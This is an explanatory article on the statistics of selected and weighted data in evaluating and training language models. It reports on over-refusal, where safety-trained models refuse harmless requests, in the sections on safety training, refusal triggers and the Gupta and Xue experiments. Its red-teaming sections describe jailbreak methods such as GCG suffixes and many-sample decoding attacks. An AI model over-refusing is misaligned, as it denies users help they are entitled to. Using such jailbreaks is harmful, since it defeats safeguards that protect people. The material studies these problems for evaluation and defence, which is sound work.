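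Early stopping can also keep a model's probabilities well calibrated. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model with more parameters than examples can give well-calibrated probabilities if training stops early, but that its logarithmic loss on new data grows without limit as training continues. For the chat service's borderline messages, a network that memorises all 300 labels will be close to certain about each message, with or without weights, when the correct probability is 20%.

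Regularisation can also restore the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of it, while dropout did not. The penalty's strength controls how much the weights matter, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to choose it. Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty too weak to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data leaves the final model almost unchanged.

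Developers can change the loss instead. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replace the exponential tail with one that shrinks more slowly as the margin *m* grows, such as 1/*m*. A weight of 180 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 180, however large the margin is. They trained networks beyond the point where they classified every training image correctly, using cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one and photographs of faces. With weights, the new loss raised test accuracy by as much as 9 percentage points over the usual one. The best weights were more extreme than the textbook ones. In their theory, a class ten times rarer than the other needs a weight of about 1,000.

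Weights also work when developers retrain only the last layer of a large network, because that layer often has too few parameters to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that gives two classes equal error rates under the squared loss. If the rare class has share π and the layer has δ parameters per example, it is

(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

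When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and the model has one parameter for every five examples, equalising the errors on the two classes takes a weight of 7, while the ratio of class sizes would suggest 4. With more than two parameters for every five examples, no weight equalises the errors. In tests on images, smaller samples also tended to need larger weights.

Both papers aim for equal performance across classes or groups, so their weights are unsuitable for restoring a target population in which harm is rare. But the papers show that an unbiased training loss does not necessarily produce the best network.

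Importance weights may also matter less for a flexible network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that these weights align the training loss with the population's error, but that long training without them can sometimes compensate by making the loss small everywhere. If a network can draw several boundaries, it can classify group B correctly from a few of that group's labels, and the weight on those labels hardly matters.

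### The cost of large weights

Where weights do have an effect, a few examples can dominate the result, as they do in the chat service's set of 400 labels.

| Group | Labels | Weight | Share of total weight | Effect of one wrong label on the estimated harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly benign | 50 | 180 | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Borderline | 300 | 3 | 9% | 0.03 points |
| Plainly harmful | 50 | 2 | 1% | 0.02 points |

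If a reviewer mislabels one plainly benign message as harmful, the weighted count of harmful messages rises from 280 to 460, and the estimated harmful share of traffic from 2.8% to 4.6%. In training, that one label counts as much as the labels on 60 borderline messages.

Label errors also affect random sampling. If reviewers mislabel 2% of plainly benign messages, both methods overestimate the count by 180 on average. But a random sample of 400 would contain about seven of these mistakes, each counted as 25 messages, while the weighted set would average about one, and often have none or two, each counted as 180.

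Survey statisticians summarise the cost of unequal weights with Kish's formula for the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 400 labels, the effective sample size is 10,000² / 1,622,900, or about 62. A random sample of 62 labels would estimate the harmful share with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, but the weighted estimate's standard error was only 0.2 points, smaller than 400 random labels would give.

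The two figures differ because Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, and here they are closely related. The messages with a weight of 180 are all benign, so it makes no difference which 50 of them the developers drew. The formula would be about right for something unrelated to the groups, such as the share of messages sent from a phone, or for random reviewing mistakes. If 2% of all labels are wrong, the mistakes add about 1.8 points of random error to the weighted estimate and 0.7 to an estimate from 400 random labels, as expected from samples of 62 and 400.

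Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class still changed a network's predictions after long training, when weighting did not. Developers could therefore discard labeled messages until the set matches the traffic, but this has a similar drawback. Keeping each message with a probability proportional to its weight would leave about 56 of the 400, with only five of the 300 borderline messages.

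A compromise is to use weights less extreme than the correct ones. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) analyses linear regression on data from two groups. With unlimited data the best weights restore the groups' true proportions, but with limited data they can differ considerably, because some bias is worth accepting for a larger reduction in variance. If the chat company capped its weights at 30, the effective sample size would rise to about 130. The estimated harmful share would be 11.2%, which is useless as a measurement. A flexible classifier could still learn the correct 20% rate for borderline messages, because all of them have the same weight. (Overfitting is not an issue when developers test a finished model, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend the full LURE weights there.)

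### Missing selection records

Most datasets come without selection probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues reviewed 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images with neural networks. Two mentioned the bias and none corrected it, which left little reason to save the probabilities.

Developers can sometimes estimate the weights afterwards by comparing the dataset with a random sample from the target population. They train a second classifier to tell which of the two an example came from. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an example probability *c* of coming from the dataset, the example's weight is (1 − *c*)/*c*. A random sample of 400 messages from the chat service would contain about 360 plainly benign, 36 borderline and 4 plainly harmful ones, compared with 50, 300 and 50 in the labelled set. The estimated weights are 7.2, 0.12 and 0.08, which are in the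 same proportions as the true weights of 180, 3 and 2. The estimate for plainly harmful messages is unreliable, because a random sample could easily contain two or six of them instead of four.

This works only if the two sets overlap. Byrd and Lipton note that practitioners estimate such ratios when both distributions cover the same inputs. Overlap is hard to get with full texts. A strong classifier may recognise nearly every message in the dataset by its date or formatting, which would give most messages weights close to zero and let a few dominate. Comparing broad groups instead avoids this problem, but assumes that selection was random within each group.

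The random sample needs no labels if selection depended only on the input. If the company had instead collected its old classifier's errors, weights estimated from the texts could reduce the share of borderline messages, but all 180 of those messages would still be harmful, so the company would have to label the random sample too.

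## Measuring failure rates on selected examples

Importance weights matter more for testing a model than for training one. A neural network trained on selected examples often does as well without weights, but an uncorrected error rate measured on those examples is misleading. On the chat service's 400 labelled messages, the classifier that flags only obvious harm appeared to be wrong 15% of the time, but its true error rate was 1.8%.

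Uncertainty sampling causes the same problem, because the examples a model is least sure about tend to be harder than average. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) adds that the overstatement is larger for overconfident models. Two models with the same risk could therefore get different scores, and developers who use these scores to choose between models could pick a worse one.

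### Tests built to defeat one model

The ranking of the models is even less reliable when the examples were chosen because one of the models failed on them. Suppose classifier A gets 400 of 10,000 messages wrong, classifier B gets 600 wrong, and 200 of these mistakes are shared. A is the better classifier, but on a test made of its 400 mistakes, it scores zero while B gets half right. If the test is made of B's mistakes instead, B scores zero and A gets two-thirds right. A third classifier built from the same pretrained model as A would probably share many of A's mistakes, so the first test would be unfair to it too.

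Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset. It trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations of one model, the adversary, using random subsets of the data. It then drops the examples that most of these classifiers get right and repeats this on what remains. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with each of the 18 models as the adversary, then tested separately trained copies of all 18 on each filtered set.

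One of the four datasets was MNLI, in which, as in Adversarial NLI, models classify the relation of one sentence to another as one of three types. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models changed with the adversary. Nearly every model fell several places on the set filtered with its own pretrained model, and none rose. Some of the changes were probably noise, because scores on the hardest MNLI sets all lay between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a few examples to change a model's rank. But noise would also have moved some of the middle-ranked models up, so it doesn't explain these drops. The rankings changed less on two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where stronger models still tended to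 score higher.

Filtering also favoured examples with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI test example, and the stronger the adversary, the less they had agreed on the surviving examples. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, a comparison of models on the filtered set depends heavily on the least trusted labels.

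Phang and colleagues were more cautious about tests that people write to fool a model. RoBERTa-Large, which writers had targeted in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. We would expect this if the test is unfair to its target, but only two of the 18 models had been targets in the available datasets, and the researchers drew no strong conclusion. All 18 models were also small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

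### Attack success rates and the frequency of harm

Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts in a test set that produce a harmful response. This rate leaves out how often anyone sends such prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a model causes harm, though people easily read it that way. In the following invented example, 1 request in 10,000 resembles an attack.

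| Type of request | Requests per million | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-like | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 0.01% | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.013% | 130 |

Ordinary requests cause about three-quarters of the failures, although each is 3,000 times less likely to cause one than an attack is. Halving the failure rate on ordinary requests would prevent 50 failures per million requests, compared with 15 from halving the attack success rate. A red-team test set contains no ordinary requests, so it would show only the smaller improvement.

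Attacks would still account for three-quarters of the harm if a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary failure. Their share of traffic can also change, because attackers adapt and a method that works may attract more people to try it. Estimating harm requires the success rate, the number of attempts and the severity of the result.

Few safety tests supply all of these. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or only on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

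Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in real conversations. In a published test, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. These categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of real queries in WildChat. Multiplying gives about 11 and 69 failures per million queries, so a twofold difference in failure rates becomes a sixfold difference in estimated frequency. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts about self-harm are about as difficult as the ones users send. If its designers chose harder prompts, the estimate is too high.

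### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. A two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another would fail this condition, however large the trials. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately.

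One of their examples involves two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a chat model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues, who developed Generation Exploitation, reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

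The comparison counted success differently for the two methods. GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for judging. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses was harmful. The 89% may be the right figure for an attacker who can try hundreds of times, but it can't show that Generation Exploitation works better than GCG.

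Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. The large gains came from taking many varied responses and counting the best one. In a separate test, they sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no attack and a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, which used a different judge, had reported 88% for the best method on that model.

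Errors by the judge can break the second condition. Judges are usually language models, and they may make different mistakes on different systems. In an invented example, two systems each give harmful responses half the time. For the first system, the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both systems, so reporting it would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

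The prompts can be invalid too. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Of ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, so a high success rate in that category is weak evidence about safety.

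### What a clean result shows

Sometimes a model passes every prompt in a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what this is worth for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the model's true failure rate on such prompts is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 520 trials, this falls to 5% when *p* is 0.57%. A clean result therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

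A clean result on 520 prompts is less reassuring when the harm is rare. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of seeing no failures is 59% at the old rate and 77% at the new one. A clean result therefore shifts the odds toward the new rate by a factor of only about 1.3, and someone who had thought the rates equally likely would still give the old one a probability of 44%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure. If the claimed drop were from 1% to 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts would shift the odds by a factor of about 14.

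These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark trials are rarely independent. Benchmarks often include many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per request and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten variants per request and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends modeling the clustering statistically to get the exact bound.

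A person who adapts each prompt to the model's last response has run only one trial, even after a hundred prompts. That one trial can still provide strong evidence. If a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Developers therefore also need to know how often the red team succeeds against models they would consider acceptable, which is hard to measure.

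A clean result also bounds the failure rate only for the kind of prompts tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

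In the example of a million requests, a model that resisted every attack would pass AdvBench and still fail 100 times on ordinary requests. To bound its failure rate on ordinary requests at 0.01%, an evaluator would have to test about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and see no failures.

### Stratified sampling of moderation decisions

Random sampling on that scale requires a lot of labeling, but developers can choose which examples to label and still get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if they control the selection probabilities. The simplest way is stratified sampling, which the chat company used when it sampled at random within each group of messages.

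Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, apply it to social media moderation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. Taken literally, accuracy is a poor measure. Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter for 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified about 94% correctly.

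They argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead. Precision is easy to estimate by labelling a random sample of the removed comments. Recall is harder because it requires an estimate of how many harmful comments are still visible, and these are rare. A classifier first scores all the visible comments and sorts them into groups of equal size. Reviewers label about 50 comments from each group to see how mixed it is, then label more from the most mixed groups. A bad classifier makes the groups less useful, so reviewers need to label more comments. It can't bias the estimate, though, because people decide every label.

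Wei and colleagues also tried this on personal attacks in six Reddit forums. Reviewers labelled 400 visible comments from each forum. From these labels, the researchers calculated how many comments a platform would need to label to estimate the share of personal attacks to within 20% of its value. For r/politics, it would need 1,033 with stratified sampling and 1,401 with random sampling. The moderators' recall was at most about 10% there and at most 84% in a forum for legal advice. These are upper bounds because the researchers counted every removed comment as a personal attack.

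### Active testing

Stratified sampling gives every example in a group the same selection probability, while active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced, sets a separate probability for each example. It bases that probability on the loss that a second model, the surrogate, predicts for the example, and corrects for the uneven selection with LURE weights.

A good rule for choosing training examples may work badly for choosing test examples. A classifier that has already learned the 20% rate can't learn more from extra labels on the chat service's borderline messages. But all 180 mistakes made by the classifier that flags only plain harm are in those messages, so a test has to sample them heavily. In the experiments, BALD, which is meant to avoid such messages, was less useful for testing than simply favouring examples with uncertain predictions.

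The choice of surrogate also matters. Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 pictures of clothing and used its uncertainty to choose the test examples. The resulting estimate was worse than one from random sampling, probably because the network was confident about many of its mistakes. The best surrogate they tried was a random forest, which takes much less compute. It makes different mistakes from the network's, so it can identify examples the network gets confidently wrong.

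*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reduced the computation enough to use the method on models with 70 billion parameters. The surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. It needs no further training and can be a tenth of the size of the tested model. On four text-classification tasks, the squared error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%. The paper doesn't convert these reductions into labels saved, but squared error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction would save very roughly a third of them.

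Active testing failed in one case, because of incorrect labels, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate was used to select film reviews for testing a similar model. Of the 136 reviews on which the tested model had the highest losses, 67% were mislabelled, and active testing worked again after the researchers removed all 136. A strong surrogate is probably confident about such reviews, so few of them enter the sample, and those that do combine a large weight with a large, spurious loss. The failure did not occur with the smaller surrogate.

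The table compares how many labels different methods saved while matching the precision of random sampling. For language models that write out full answers, Liu and colleagues used groups rather than individual probabilities.

| Study | What it measured | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Toxic comments that a filter missed (simulation) | Up to about 50% |
| Wei and colleagues | Personal attacks in six Reddit forums | 15% to 42% |
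| Kossen and colleagues | Loss on two simpler image datasets | About 75% |
| Kossen and colleagues | Loss on CIFAR-100, images in 100 classes | About 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy on four question sets | 15% to 28% |

The image results used ensembles of networks trained on 50,000 labelled images as surrogates, and few developers will have surrogates that good for a new safety test. Liu and colleagues wouldn't have saved much more by dividing their labels between groups better. On one question set, their method reduced the squared error to 84% of random sampling's, and it would have fallen to 83% if they had known exactly how varied each group was.

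### Active statistical inference

People who collect labels often want a quantity other than a model's error, such as the share of traffic that is harmful. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, label mostly the examples on which a model is uncertain and rely on its predictions where it is confident. In its simplest form, the estimate is the average over the whole pool of

*f*(*x*) + (*s*/*p*) × (*y* − *f*(*x*)),

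where *f*(*x*) is the prediction, *y* the true label, *p* the selection probability, and *s* is 1 if a person labels the example and 0 otherwise. The second term averages out to *y* − *f*(*x*), so the whole expression averages out to *y*, even if the predictions are poor. Suppose a model's predictions for the chat service add up to 250 harmful messages, and the weighted corrections from the labelled messages add up to 30. The estimate is then 280.

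Zrnic and Candès prove that their confidence intervals are valid for any model and any distribution of data. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, their method needed far fewer labels than methods that choose examples without regard to the model's uncertainty.

As in active testing, the few labelled examples on which the model was confidently wrong cause large corrections to the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can therefore produce noisy estimates and wide intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this problem by learning how strongly to favour uncertain examples. It considers a set of smooth rules and chooses the one that gives the least variable estimate.

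### Rates for very rare failures

With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even 30,000 random requests would usually contain no failures. Several papers from 2026 therefore make failures more common in their samples and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular query. It samples responses from a second model and weights each one by the tested model's probability of writing it, divided by the second model's. If the tested model is 1,000 times less likely than the second model to write a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

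*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to test questions. The method learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and draws more of them. It also mixes in some questions from the original distribution to limit the weights.

Both estimates are unbiased only if the altered sampling can produce every failure that the tested model can, and in practice a tiny chance of producing a failure may not be enough. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a version of the model altered to fail more often, and in one run 124 of its 1,024 responses were failures. If the original model has another way of failing that the altered one rarely shows, a sample of practical size will probably miss it, and the weighted estimate will be too low. The paper therefore reports an extrapolation from how the failure rate changes with the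 strength of the alteration, and uses the weighted estimate as a check. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the strength of the alteration.

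## Safety training on red-team prompts

Developers make language models safer by fine-tuning them on red-team prompts paired with safe responses, usually refusals. This training often causes over-refusal, in which the model starts refusing harmless requests, usually those that resemble harmful ones. Much of the problem comes from how red-teaming selects prompts. A prompt enters the dataset only if somebody thinks of it and, in many collections, only if the target model gives a harmful response.

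*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets, all with a background in computer science. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through possible prompts and judged it by how often the attacks worked and how much of the prompt space the attacks covered. Nineteen worked only with single prompts, so their datasets contain no conversations that become harmful over several messages. Ten reused other people's datasets and so inherited the creators' decisions about what counts as harm.

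The dataset also depends on the target model. Requests that the model already refuses are excluded, so the remaining prompts reflect one model's weaknesses at one point in time.

### Two earlier experiments

Researchers studied adversarial training data in other tasks before it became common in safety work. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on reading comprehension. Workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. The researchers randomly assigned them to write questions that would fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model involved. Workers in the first two groups earned a bonus for every question their model got wrong.

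To study the BERT group, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions on each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the BERT group wrote, including those that failed to fool BERT, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, which the workers had not tried to fool, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

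| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adversarial questions, written against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

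Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. BERT models trained on ordinary questions scored significantly higher than those trained on adversarial questions on 9 of 12 tests from other sources, often by more than 10 points.

Much of the loss came from keeping only the successful questions. Training on all the attempts preserved the gain on adversarial tests and reduced the loss on other tests. On SQuAD, for example, RoBERTa scored 1 point lower than with ordinary training, instead of 6.4 points lower. A red team that throws away its failed attempts may therefore be making its training data worse.

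The workers' incentives help explain this. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so workers who noticed had little reason to write more. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT.

That experiment had only one round. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. The task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Some workers wrote sentences with no model to fool, some tried to fool a model that never changed, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, all about the same ten paragraphs, and other workers checked the labels. The test set was about 1,000 separate sentences that researchers had written without trying to fool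 a model.

After four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After 20, the data written against the changing model did best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary data reached about 79%. The data written against the fixed model came in between. Retraining makes old tricks stop working, so workers have to find new ones, and the sentences written against the changing model were the most varied. They also cost about twice as much per example as ordinary ones.

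The advantage carried over to a newer model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with this data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. But on two standard tests that used texts other than the ten paragraphs, all three kinds of data gave similar results. Many rounds of adversarial writing can therefore cover a narrow subject well, but these results are weak evidence that they would cover everything people ask a chatbot.

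In both experiments, the right answers to adversarial examples varied, so a model couldn't do well by giving them all the same answer. In safety training, the right response to nearly every red-team prompt is a refusal. Suppose 1,000 requests to a chatbot have the elaborate wording typical of attacks, and 300 of them are harmful. A red-team dataset may include all 300 and none of the 700 harmless ones. A model trained on it can get every example right by refusing anything with elaborate wording.

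Neither the log-odds correction nor importance weights can repair this, because the harmless requests with elaborate wording had no chance of selection.

### Training on a model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) applied hard-example mining to safety training in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* and measured the over-refusal it caused. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of attacks, and had the target model respond to each one 64 times. Three safety classifiers judged every response by majority vote. A prompt's difficulty was the share of its responses judged harmful.

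A prompt was eligible if some of its 64 responses were harmful and some were not. By this measure, the model had nothing to learn from prompts that never produced a harmful response, and prompts that always did left it no safe response to imitate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response, 5 always did, and 2,388 were eligible. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the numbers were 2,504, 8 and 2,488.

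On the 8B model, 52% of the eligible prompts produced harmful responses less than 10% of the time. Some of these prompts may have entered the pool through a judging error. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, and errors were independent across responses, a prompt that never produced a harmful response would still have a 47% chance of at least one flag in 64 responses. Such prompts would mostly have very low difficulty scores, so they would be more common in a random half of the pool than in the hardest half.

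Gupta and colleagues paired each eligible prompt with one of the model's own safe responses, chosen at random, and used the same pairing throughout. They compared five training sets:

- the hardest half of the pool
- a random half of the pool
- the same number of plain benign prompts, as a control
- the hardest half, alternating one to one with attack-like benign prompts
- the random half, alternating with the same benign prompts

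The attack-like benign prompts are written like attacks but ask for something harmless. The researchers paired them with responses in which the model had complied. The table shows the attack success rate on separate WildJailbreak prompts and how often the models refused two kinds of benign prompt.

| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: attack-like benign refused | 8B: plain benign refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: attack-like benign refused | 3B: plain benign refused |
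|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Plain benign prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half with attack-like benign | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half with attack-like benign | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

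Training on attacks alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models then refused most benign prompts that looked like attacks and about a third to a half of plain benign prompts. Adding benign prompts to the training data reversed much of this over-refusal but also lost some of the safety gain. On a second set of attacks, WildGuardMix, 4.4% succeeded against the 8B model trained on the random half with benign prompts, slightly more than the 3.2% before this training.

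These figures don't directly show whether the models learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more likely to refuse in general. A rough check is to divide the odds that an attack fails by the odds that the model refuses a harmless prompt that resembles an attack. If training had only raised the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every prompt, this ratio would stay the same.

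For the 8B model, the ratio was about 27 before training. It fell to about 9 after training on either half alone, so the model became worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. With benign prompts added, the ratio was 19 for the hardest half and 27 for the random half, about the same as before training. For the 3B model, the ratio started at 24, fell to about 10, and recovered only to between 12 and 15 with benign prompts added. The check is rough because an attack can also fail when the model gives a harmless answer instead of refusing.

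### The effect of the pool

Most of the over-refusal came from something the random and hardest halves of the prompts had in common. On the 8B model, the random half raised refusal of attack-like benign prompts by 56 points, and the hardest half raised it by 61. The control raised it by 10 points, so fine-tuning itself may account for a small part of the increase. On the 3B model, the random half caused slightly more over-refusal than the hardest half.

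The training sets came from the same eligible pool, which excluded prompts the model always handled safely. They also shared a source, WildJailbreak's harmful section, where every prompt looks like an attack and asks for something harmful. Gupta and colleagues did not train on a random sample of all 5,000 prompts, so their experiment can't separate these two possible causes. The source is the more likely cause, because a random sample would also have contained no benign prompts that look like attacks.

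Choosing the hardest half mattered more once the training set included benign prompts. On the 8B model, it lowered attack success from 7.9% to 5.1% but raised refusal of attack-like benign prompts from 30% to 49%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half help the model make finer distinctions. They report one random seed, and the control shifted the 3B model's attack success by 8 points for no obvious reason. The 3-point drop in attack success is therefore uncertain, though it is more credible because both models changed in the same direction.

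Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the share of harmful requests in the target population. Suppose a service receives 10,000 attack-like requests and 1,000 are harmful. Choosing the hardest half would prevent about 28 harmful responses and cause about 1,710 more refusals of harmless requests, or 61 for each harmful response prevented. If half the requests were harmful, it would cause about 7 such refusals for each harmful response prevented. Developers can't determine the share of harmful requests from the red-team dataset.

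### Harmless wording as a cue for refusal

Much of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. The phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but if they appear in training only in requests paired with refusals, the model may learn to refuse requests that contain them. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

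To test this, they asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. They also had GPT-4o rewrite these harmless versions at three levels, each less similar to the original than the last. At the third level, the request no longer mentioned a filing cabinet and was about safely obtaining documents from an office.

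The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 from which other developers had removed the safety training. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 4% of the harmless versions closest in wording to the harmful prompts. After training only on harmful prompts with refusals, it refused all of these harmless versions, but it also refused 96% of the least similar ones, so it had learned to refuse almost anything. When training also included benign data, it refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the least similar ones, as one would expect if the model treated the shared wording as a cue to refuse.

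Their remedy is to train on the harmless versions too, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | With 22,000 generic benign examples | With 248 matched benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, benign requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
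| GSM8K, school maths problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard benign requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples caused far less over-refusal than a generic set almost 90 times as large, with a modest loss of safety. In this experiment, refusals on every benign test were still higher than before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level.

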